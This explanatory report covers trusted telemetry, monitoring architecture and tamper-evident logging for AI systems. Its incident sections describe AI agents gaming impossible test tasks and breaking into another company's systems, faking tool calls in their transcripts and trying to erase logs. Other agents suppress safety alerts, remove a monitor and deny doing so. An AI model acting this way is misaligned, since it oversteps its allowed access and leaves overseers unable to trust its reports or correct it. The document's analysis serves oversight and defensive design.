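# Trusted telemetry and assurance tiers for monitoring AI systems in safety-critical use

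## What does it mean to trust telemetry from an AI system?

Telemetry is data about a running system that goes to the people or programs monitoring it, usually from a distance. For an AI system, it includes logs, sensor measurements, the model's inputs and outputs, and the alerts that other software generates from these. Nurses, plant engineers and regulators seldom watch an AI system at work, so they use its telemetry to decide whether to leave it running, correct it or switch it off.

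*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a paper on AI agents that manage computer networks, treats telemetry as uncertain evidence because it may be incomplete and a compromised device can inject misleading logs or counters. An agent or a person who reasons correctly from false data can still do the wrong thing. "Trusted telemetry" is telemetry that someone has reason to believe beyond the sender's word, and much of the difficulty is in specifying exactly what they have reason to believe.

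### A waterworks with an AI controller

A hypothetical waterworks treats 400 cubic metres of river water an hour, adding chlorine to kill bacteria. Too little chlorine leaves the water unsafe, and a large overdose is harmful. An AI controller sets the dose. It consists of a language model inside a harness, the software that runs an AI agent, passes its requests to tools and usually writes its log. Every minute the controller reads a flow meter and a chlorine sensor at the outlet, then commands the dosing pumps. The log entry for 02:14 on an ordinary night shows a flow of 400 cubic metres an hour, chlorine at 0.5 milligrams per litre, a pump rate of 480 grams an hour, and a short reason from the model. The control room follows this log on a screen, and the regulator receives a copy. Both are relying parties, meaning that they make decisions based on the telemetry. The regulator may well be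 investigating the operator, the company that runs the works, rather than the AI.

The most relevant guidance for such a plant is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. A day later, WaterISAC shared the guidance with water utilities in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) and warned that attackers increasingly target the control systems of critical infrastructure. CISA urges caution wherever AI directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it, and says language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such plants. The invented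 works goes further than CISA advises, so its control room staff depend even more on the information they see on screen.

### The telemetry path

The telemetry path is every link from an event to the person or program that acts on the report of it. CISA sorts industrial equipment by the Purdue Model, which runs from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The path at the waterworks crosses most of these levels.

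The telemetry begins with the chlorine sensor, a level 0 device that measures the water touching its tip. Its reading represents the whole outlet only if that water is typical of the outlet.

A recorder then turns events into entries. A local controller at level 1 records the sensor reading, and the harness records what the model received and what it commanded. Whoever configures the recorder decides what counts as an event. CISA wants plants to log the inputs and outputs of AI components and to identify the AI separately from ordinary user and machine accounts, so that an investigator can tell whether the model or a night engineer changed a pump. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) ask for much more from general-purpose agents: incoming messages, tool calls, permission checks, use of credentials, changes to memory, and network requests.

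Transport carries the entries across the plant network, which can lose, delay, repeat or alter them. They end up in a store, here a historian, the level 3 database where a plant keeps its measurements. Anyone with write access to the store can change past entries.

The reader is the software that fetches entries and draws the screen. It summarises the entries, which can hide abnormal readings. If chlorine stands at 0.6 for fifty minutes and at zero for ten, the hourly average is exactly 0.5, the normal figure. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a screen that shows 85% confidence in approving a refund. That figure combines 95% from a compromised fraud-detection agent with 60% from a policy-checking agent. An investigator cannot find the manipulation from a log that keeps only the displayed number.

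The alert is the last step. At the waterworks, a rule triggers a telephone call when chlorine stays below 0.2 for five minutes, and somebody has to answer the call and believe it. CISA warns that false alarms from AI add to the mental load on staff, distract them and can lead to further human error. A path can work correctly up to the telephone call and still fail if nobody answers or believes it. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for security hardware, similarly says that signed reports from devices have no effect on security if they end up in a log that nobody checks.

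### Six properties

People who call telemetry "trusted" may mean any of six things, and each can fail while the other five hold.

| Property | Meaning | A failure at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The data come from the source named on them | A laptop on the plant network sends readings under the chlorine sensor's name |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed an entry since the recorder wrote it | Someone edits a pump rate of 4,800 grams an hour down to 480 |
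| Completeness | The record holds every relevant event | A maintenance script drives the pump directly, and the harness never logs it |
| Freshness | The report describes the present state | The screen shows last night's readings while the pump stands idle |
| Availability | The data arrive when someone needs them | The link to the control room drops at 02:00 and returns at breakfast |
| Truth of content | The data match the world | Film on the sensor holds its reading at 0.5 while the water has 0.1 |

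Integrity is the easiest property to mistake for truth. The US Department of Defense (1985), in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (the "Orange Book"), defined data integrity as agreement with the source documents and freedom from accidental or malicious alteration. By that definition, a false reading has perfect integrity if it matches its source and is never altered. Adding sensors is of limited help because, as *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* points out, correlated sensors may agree and still be wrong. For example, two chlorine sensors on the same blocked sampling pipe could both give the same wrong reading.

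Completeness also needs to be treated separately from integrity. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what groups of AI agents do, makes it its own requirement and defines it only relative to a channel. A reviewer can use numbered entries to detect that entry 17 is missing from the harness's log, but not to learn anything about the maintenance script, whose commands never entered that channel.

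Strengthening one property can also weaken another. Rejecting every report without a valid signature gives a control room more assurance of origin but reduces availability, because operators lose data from a working sensor when a certificate expires.

### Hashes, signatures and nonces

Three cryptographic tools recur in nearly every scheme for protecting telemetry.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. Changing 480 to 481 in one log entry produces an entirely different hash, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A regulator who holds the hash of last night's log can therefore check whether this morning's copy matches. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who changes the log can also replace a hash stored beside it. Hashes also save space. Because full logs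 from long runs are expensive, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends records that hold identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the content. Such a record can reveal that the content has changed, but it can't restore deleted content.

A signer uses a private key to create a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key signed exactly these data. Trusted Computing Group describes a device with a built-in key pair and a certificate from the vendor vouching for the key. The device signs claims about itself, and a distant verifier checks them against a policy. A valid signature is evidence of the data's origin and integrity, but not of their truth, since a signature over the fouled sensor's 0.5 verifies as well as any other.

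A nonce is a number that its sender uses only once. The control room sends a new random nonce with its request, and the device includes it in the signed reply. A recording of yesterday's reply fails the check because it contains yesterday's nonce. The nonce shows only that the device signed the reply after the request arrived. A device that answers with a stored reading from an hour ago still passes, unless it also signs a trustworthy time of measurement.

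### Who or what corrupts the path

Suppose the waterworks has its harness sign every log entry. How much this helps depends on whether the problem comes from a fault, an outsider, the AI system, the operator or the hardware maker.

Faults are unintentional, as when film grows on a sensor, a disk fills or a clock drifts. Signing the telemetry does not reveal that film is distorting a reading, but a second sensor of a different type, on a separate channel, probably would. The second sensor, however, offers little protection against an intruder who can write to both channels.

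Signatures work best against an outsider on the network, who cannot alter signed entries without detection. But some outsiders can mislead a system without altering any entries. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an attack on AI agents that manage cloud systems, in which crafted requests planted misleading telemetry and steered the agents into compromising their own clusters. Signatures on that telemetry would presumably have verified, because the system itself recorded the attacker's text from the requests. Cleaning the telemetry according to its structure before the agents read it blocked the attacks, with no loss in normal performance.

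An AI system may be able to alter its own log. Pirch and colleagues tested four widely used open-source agents and found that, on three of them, an attacker who could only send the agent messages could get its log files overwritten. The agents mostly kept simple text logs with weak protection, and a model that misbehaved without outside prompting could overwrite them in the same way. If the agent's tools can read the key used to sign the log, the agent can also sign a false history. *HANSARD* therefore requires recording to happen where the agents cannot influence it, and it does not use agents' accounts of themselves to reconstruct causes, because an agent can give a misleading rationale.

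The operator owns the signing key, the log storage and the display, and after an overdose it has a motive to misuse them. A signature made with the operator's own key doesn't protect the regulator from this, because the operator can alter the log or leave out entries before signing it. The operator can also let the retention period run out before anyone asks for the log. The adversaries in *HANSARD* include one that does this or controls a whole domain of the system.

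Waterworks must still trust the hardware maker, whose chip holds the key. Trusted Computing Group notes that customers gain some assurance when the maker and the cloud operator are separate firms, because collusion is less likely, but cloud companies increasingly build their own chips. It also concedes that an opaque hash of the software offers no meaningful protection if a state compels the provider to install a compromised version. Most waterworks will reasonably accept this risk, but they should do so knowingly.

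### The reference monitor and the trusted path

Protecting a record from the system it describes is a version of an older problem. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out a panel's solution, the reference monitor. This mechanism checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It has to meet three requirements.

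- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that a hostile program can alter is worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson showed how a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system, did not meet these requirements. The hardware confined each program to its own memory, but programs read and wrote files through the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check did not always apply. The operating system could not serve as the monitor itself because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

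The same requirements apply to a recorder. At the waterworks, engineers could place a small program between the harness and the pumps to forward and record each command. If the model could not modify this program, the pumps accepted commands from nowhere else, and the code were short enough to check in full, engineers would have good grounds to believe that the list of pump commands was complete and unaltered, even if the model were hostile. Many agents have nothing like this. Pirch and colleagues, who treat the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the operating system's kernel, found that the model, tools, memory and file access often share one zone of trust, and that some rules exist only as instructions in plain language.

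A sound record still has to reach a person. The Orange Book, which also sorted computer systems into graded classes, addressed this with the trusted path, a mechanism that lets someone at a terminal communicate directly with the protected core of the system and that untrusted software cannot imitate. The obvious threat was a program that draws a false login screen to collect passwords. For the stricter form, the Department of Defense required the path to be "logically isolated and unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". Staff in the waterworks control room need the same assurance about what they read. If the AI system can draw on the screen where they look for "dosing normal", it can show that message when it is false. The small recorder behind the screen would then not protect anyone at the time, though its record may help a later inquiry.

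### The root of trust

Anderson acknowledged that the reference monitor assumes reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. Every scheme for trusted telemetry relies on similar assumptions. The regulator trusts the log because of a signature, the signature because of a key, the key because of a chip, and the chip because of its maker's certificate, which the regulator accepts without further checking.

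Engineers call the component at the end of such a chain the root of trust. The *roots of trust* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". Under the international standard ISO/IEC 11889, as quoted in the *root of trust* entry of AKIT, an Estonian security dictionary, the component has to behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehaviour. Since the evidence ends there, a good design makes the root of trust small and gives control of it to someone with little reason to cheat.

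Two parties that rely on the same log can need different roots of trust. The waterworks control room is worried about an intruder on the network or a misbehaving model, so it can rely on a key that the company holds. A regulator investigating the company cannot rely on that key, and would want one kept in a device that the company does not control. Calling the log "trusted" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader and the root of trust are both named.

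## How have monitoring records failed in practice?

Outside attackers, operators and AI systems have all corrupted or withheld records that other people relied on. The documented cases are a skewed sample because they leave out false records that nobody detected. They are still the best available guide to where telemetry paths fail and whether signing the entries would have helped.

### An outside attacker: Stuxnet

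Stuxnet is a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It sabotaged gas centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by infecting the Siemens controllers that ran the machinery. Like the local controller in the invented waterworks, these controllers sit between the sensors and everything people see.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the control-systems engineer Ralph Langner, describes how one part of the Stuxnet worm attacked the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. The worm first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values. During the attack, it played them in a loop to the plant's own control program, which passed them on to the control room, so staff and automatic alarms both received normal readings. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien, describes a second deception. When an engineer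 used an infected workstation to inspect a controller's program, the worm hid the code it had added.

Both analyses rely on the worm's code, not on records from Natanz, so they can only infer what the staff saw on any particular day. The Symantec team also found the replay code inactive in the versions it studied, while Langner places it in an earlier form of the attack. The design is still clear enough to show that cryptography would have helped little.

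The equivalent at a waterworks is a local controller that keeps reporting 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre while the pumps run at ten times their normal rate. The intruder's code runs inside the device that holds the signing key, so it could sign old values in reply to a fresh nonce. A separate chlorine sensor with its own display, or a technician with a test kit, would be more likely to reveal the true level.

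### Operators: Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a good record of a serious crash but gave regulators an incomplete account of it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

US rules require companies to report such crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Cruise's first reports left out the dragging. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA. That November, in a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Justice Department, it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

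California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, while Cruise said that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to show regulators the whole video but that a bad internet connection had probably disrupted playback in some meetings. Staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud, relying on the video to show it. Even on this more charitable account, the regulators depended on a company employee to choose the clip, play it and point out what mattered.

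In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit in the federal court in Miami, the parties disputed whether Tesla still had the data from a crash. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the vehicle. The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted the data that the car's Autopilot computer had recorded around the moment of impact, but Tesla said it did not have them. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered data from the computer showing that the car had sent a crash file to Tesla's servers within minutes, and Tesla later found its copy.

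The plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding evidence. Tesla denied any intent and blamed mistakes in its handling of the data. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The case was mainly about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, so the verdict does not settle whether anyone hid the file on purpose.

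In both cases the cars recorded the crashes, but outsiders could get the records only through the company under scrutiny or, in the Tesla case, by taking apart the hardware. Signing the entries would not have solved this, because the records were already genuine. Outsiders would depend less on the company if an outside party held the logs from the start.

### AI agents: the evidence from the Hugging Face incident

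In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and the agents were trying to get passing scores on its tasks, some of which were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 joined the attack.

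OpenAI then invited in two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), discusses the quality of its evidence unusually openly.

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. To estimate how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. The agents with transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but most transcripts lacked some of their agent's actions, partly because the software environments had reset during the runs. METR believes it had a bit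 over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

This percentage covers only the main board. The agents also exchanged messages elsewhere on the same internal service, and some passed files through outside websites. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages on that service. METR found this estimate consistent with what it knew but did not investigate it carefully.

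The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times for each run, and no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them itself and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Investigators need the order of the agents' actions to work out which agent influenced which, and in this incident that order is partly an estimate.

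METR also estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained false tool calls. A tool call is an agent's request to run a command or use a program, and in these cases the agent had deliberately made the transcript differ from what ran. Every case METR found was a small test and easy to spot. It looked for subtler or larger deceptions and found none. METR concedes that sufficiently good tampering would leave no sign in a transcript, but argues that agents capable of it would probably have left some half-successful attempts too. This argument is sensible, but it assumes that the agents' skill grew gradually and that the transcripts METR received included the intermediate attempts.

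Of the six properties, these false entries lacked truth of content, because they were wrong when they were written. Many agents also aimed to edit or delete their logs afterwards, and doing so would have been a failure of integrity. METR found no case in which an agent succeeded, but could not rule it out. Agents had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board by then.

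Some of the evidence depends on trusting OpenAI. The company attested that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts, and METR noticed no sign that it had. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure. Their first set held only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, which overlapped with the first set. METR praises this cooperation, and the second set clearly improved the investigation, but OpenAI decided whether to provide it.

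The team also had to rely on AI agents for most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the investigators had six days on site. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One agent missed a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR did not see the model lie about the evidence, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

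### OpenAI's account of the same logs

OpenAI's technical report on the incident is more reassuring about the logs. OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see.

This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR read transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received, or if OpenAI doesn't count small and obvious tests as affecting a log. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own and did not set out to check it. Until someone compares the two sets of records, it is safer for a relying party to assume that such a transcript can contain false entries.

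The two accounts agree more closely on motive. METR found that the agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. This is somewhat reassuring for people who monitor AI systems, but a record falsified for an automated scorer is usually false for human reviewers too.

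OpenAI reacted late more because it misjudged early alerts than because its logs were incomplete. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious network activity. They traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert, on 5 July, led OpenAI to take the compromised service offline, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

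Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July by comparing their findings. OpenAI's responders had recovered stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Hugging Face's records were independent in that OpenAI did not keep them, so each company could check its account against the other's.

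Drawing on this and similar incidents, Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an essay for METR, recommends treating an agent's transcripts as untrusted input and protecting the systems that record and display them as critical security infrastructure. He reasons that records help against a hostile agent only if the agent cannot subvert them. Current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, he writes, and recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. He cites another OpenAI case in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, although the run continued for another two and a half hours.

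### Two weakened monitors at OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed a more direct example on 20 October 2026, two weeks after Rein's essay. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the company said that two of its agents had weakened an internal system for detecting misbehaviour while doing ordinary coding work. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that the models involved, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, were already available to the public.

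Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes both cases in detail. On 3 October a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from feedback that employees had left on Slack, and told it not to post anything there. The agent at first decided that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent, a second agent working under it, agreed and warned against silencing the alerts, but the first agent then changed its mind and had them suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received an alert. The agent truthfully told the researcher that it had sent no messages, but did not mention the suppressed alerts.

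At the waterworks, this would be like a dosing rule that still detects low chlorine and records every breach in the historian, but no longer triggers a call to the control room. An inspector who checked the log the next week would find it complete. The log would help an inquiry, but it would not have protected the people drinking the water.

The second case, on 6 October, damaged the monitoring itself. A user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from an existing example. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor, but it and a subagent interpreted the coding instructions as permission to leave the monitor out. The agent reported the work as finished without mentioning this, and when the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not. *HANSARD* refuses to rely on agents' accounts of themselves, and this case appears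 to support that decision.

OpenAI thinks both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. It says it has no satisfying explanation yet. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have a particular tendency to evade it and look for excuses. OpenAI plans to run paired tests, restart agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine the models' internal activity.

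If the agents were only reading instructions too broadly, clearer instructions should fix much of the problem. But if they tend to avoid monitoring, they will probably find another instruction to misread, so the monitor has to be out of their reach.

There are reasons not to overstate the two cases. OpenAI gave neither its highest severity rating, the only one that pages its security team immediately. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, adds that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected. But the facts come from the company's own disclosure, and no automatic control stopped either run. OpenAI also said it had seen several cases in which an agent that was itself monitored launched new software with monitoring switched off. An agent that can start new programs can therefore keep creating unrecorded channels.

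OpenAI first updated Auto-Review, a system in which a second model checks an agent's actions and can block them, with specific instructions to detect and stop attempts to disable monitoring. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI already expected Auto-Review to block attempts to get around security measures, so this change is modest. It also still depends on a model's judgment. OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case, a reasoned argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that falls short. This plan is closer to Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check, because whether an agent's work runs unmonitored would no longer depend on how the agent interprets its instructions.

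### Where each path failed

| Case | Link that failed | Property that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Recorder: the infected controller passed on old values | Freshness, and with it truth of content |
| Cruise | Reader: the company's account of the crash omitted the dragging | Completeness |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Store: the company did not produce a file on its own servers | Availability |
| Hugging Face incident, transcripts | Recorder: some entries were false and some actions missing | Truth of content and completeness |
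| Hugging Face incident, June alert | Alert: staff received it and let the test continue | None of the six |
| OpenAI, 3 October | Alert: findings reached the record but no person | Availability |
| OpenAI, 6 October | Recorder: the agent removed the monitor | Completeness |

Integrity does not appear in the last column because nobody has shown that a person or an agent changed an existing entry in any of these cases, although METR could not rule it out. Later edits may be rarer than omissions and false readings. They may also be harder to discover, since a carefully rewritten ordinary log file looks the same as an untouched one.

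## How can a log show that someone has altered it?

A log is tamper-evident if a reader can tell that somebody changed it after the recorder wrote it. Tamper evidence does not stop an intruder from changing or wiping the file. Only physical measures, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout, do that. The methods are decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of AI agents, traces them to the linked timestamps of Haber and Stornetta and claims no new cryptography.

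Suppose the waterworks' controller ran the pumps at 4,800 grams an hour at 02:14, ten times the normal rate, and by morning someone wants to change the log to read 480. The recorder writes one entry a minute from midnight, so this is entry 135 of the day's 1,440.

### Signatures and hash chains

The simplest protection is for the recorder to sign every entry. If someone without the key changes 4,800 to 480, the signature no longer verifies. But each signature covers only its own entry, so the same person can delete entry 135 or replace it with a genuine entry from another night. If the recorder numbers and dates the entries before signing them, a reader will notice a gap or a duplicate. The reader still won't notice if the newest entries are missing, because a log cut off after entry 134 looks the same as one whose next entry isn't due yet.

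A hash chain ties the entries together. The recorder computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Changing entry 135 changes h₁₃₅, which changes h₁₃₆, and so on up to h₁₄₄₀. Anyone who kept the day's original last hash, which is 32 bytes long, can recompute the chain and see that the new last hash doesn't match.

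However, the formula contains no secret, so an intruder who edits entry 135 can recompute the 1,305 hashes after it in a fraction of a second, and the new chain is as consistent as the old one. A hash chain therefore reveals the edit only to a reader who has a hash that the intruder could not replace. If the recorder signs the last hash, an intruder without the key can't replace it, but one who takes over the recorder also gets the key.

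### Keys that the recorder erases

If an intruder breaks into the recorder at 03:00 and finds an ordinary signing key there, he can rewrite and re-sign everything since midnight. Forward security removes this power over the past by changing the key with every entry. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee were the first to define the property for logs. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, built a complete scheme around it. Leaving out the encryption they also apply to each entry, it has three formulas:

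Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ ‖ Dⱼ)

Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)

Dⱼ is the data in entry j, and Y is a hash chain like the one above. A MAC (message authentication code) is a short tag that only someone with the key can compute or check. The recorder and a trusted machine elsewhere share a starting secret, A₀. After writing entry j and its tag Zⱼ, the recorder replaces the key Aⱼ with its hash and permanently erases the old value.

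The intruder who breaks in at 03:00 finds the key for entry 181. He can hash it to compute every later key, but he can't reverse the hash to recover the key for entry 135. He can delete entry 135, but he can't write a replacement with a valid tag. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute any key and check any tag.

The protection works only if no copy of an erased key survives. A backup or machine snapshot that contains an old key would undo the protection for every entry from that key onwards. Schneier and Kelsey also note a small gap, which is that an entry is exposed if the break-in comes after the recorder has written the entry but before the recorder has erased the key.

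They say that nothing can protect entries written after the break-in, since the machine will then record whatever the intruder wants. They also say the problem disappears if the logging machine always has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine, because it can then send each entry away as it is written. Their scheme is for machines that are only sometimes in contact. How often such a machine should report depends on how often its owner expects a break-in. A waterworks with a permanent network link has little reason to keep its only log on site, though forward-secure keys would cover entries written while the link is down.

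Using a shared secret also means that anyone who can check the tags can forge them. If the regulator holds A₀ and produces an incriminating entry, the operator can claim that the regulator forged it, and a court can't tell from the cryptography who is right. For this reason, Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012), in *Efficient, compromise resilient and append-only cryptographic schemes for secure audit logging*, object that such schemes don't work where the public must be able to audit the log. Other designs replace the tags with public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the recorder can make.

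Neither version helps against an operator who means to cheat from the start. Such an operator simply copies A₀ before the recorder erases it.

### Merkle trees

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) addresses this harder case, in which nobody trusts the logger at any time. The logger signs and publishes a short commitment to the whole log whenever it adds an event, and auditors can demand proof that the log is still consistent with earlier commitments. The paper uses a Merkle tree because such proofs would be very long with a hash chain.

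To build a Merkle tree, the logger hashes each entry to make a leaf. It then hashes the leaves in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one hash is left, the root. Each parent is H(left ‖ right), so a change to any entry changes the root.

The waterworks' log passes one million entries after a little under two years. A tree with 20 levels above the leaves has room for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. To prove that the 02:14 entry is in the log, the logger supplies the entry and the neighbouring hash at each of the 20 levels, s₁ to s₂₀. The reader hashes the entry to get x₀, then computes x₁ = H(x₀ ‖ s₁), x₂ = H(x₁ ‖ s₂) and so on, swapping the order wherever the neighbour is on the left. If x₂₀ equals the root, the entry is in the log in exactly this form. The 20 neighbouring hashes take up 640 bytes, at 32 bytes each.

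With a hash chain, the reader would need a hash for every later entry, an average of 500,000 hashes, or 16 megabytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report that their prototype returned a proof of 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so the processing load is trivial for a controller that acts once a minute.

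An inclusion proof shows only that the entry belongs to some log with that root. The reader also needs a consistency proof, which shows that today's log is yesterday's with more entries added. Suppose an auditor has the root from when the log held three entries and now receives a root for seven. The logger sends one hash for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The auditor rebuilds the old root from the hashes covering entries 1 to 3, treating the rest of the tree as empty, and rebuilds the new root from all five hashes. If both match, the logger has not changed entries 1 to 3 since the old root was computed.

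The best-known use of this structure is Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in 2013. It keeps public, append-only logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Website owners have a good reason to search these logs for certificates that someone else obtained in their site's name. A waterworks log has no readers with a similar incentive. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log nobody audits is not tamper-evident, so auditing the waterworks log has to be part of someone's job.

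### Checkpoints in other hands

A checkpoint is the logger's signature over the number of entries, the root and the time. It is perhaps a hundred bytes long and reveals nothing readable about the contents. If the waterworks sends one to the regulator every hour, the operator has until 03:00 to alter the 02:14 entry undetected. After that, an altered log will not match the checkpoint the regulator holds. The operator therefore has at most the interval between checkpoints to change an entry without detection.

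It matters who receives the checkpoints. An append-only log that the operator runs itself may show tampering, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that its readers must still trust the operator. In the Hugging Face incident, METR could only judge it unlikely that agents had altered the message board. If an outside party had held a checkpoint from before the agents broke into OpenAI's infrastructure, METR could have tested every message up to that checkpoint for alteration.

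In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compare several ways of committing to a log. The operator can sign a hash of the log and deliver it to the other party, submit it to a transparency log such as those used for certificates, or have a timestamping authority sign it together with the time. The operator can also publish the hash on a public blockchain, which is known as anchoring. They argue that a blockchain needs no advance agreement on whom to trust, which matters when two companies dispute what one's agent did to the other. They concede that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. The waterworks and its regulator have dealt with each other for years, so hourly checkpoints in the regulator's own files would be enough.

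### When the log stops early

The first 134 entries of a valid hash chain are themselves a valid hash chain. An intruder who wants to hide entry 135 but cannot forge a replacement can delete it and every later entry, and nothing in the remaining entries shows the loss.

In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the recorder ends a log properly by writing a closing record with the time and then erasing its current key. The intruder who broke in at 03:00 cannot cut the log back to 02:13 and close it there, because a closing record in that position needs the erased key for entry 135. If he cuts the log without closing it, the missing closing record reveals the cut. He also can't delete the whole log and pretend that none existed, because the recorder sent the trusted machine a notice when it opened the log.

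A controller that runs for months closes its log too rarely for this to protect the drinking water. It can instead send heartbeats, which are authenticated entries sent at fixed times even when there is nothing to report. The entry that the waterworks sends every minute already serves as a heartbeat. If entry 136 has not reached the control room by 02:16, something is wrong, but staff have to go and check whether an intruder cut the log, the recorder crashed or a cable came loose. An intruder who fully controls the recorder can also keep sending heartbeats with false contents.

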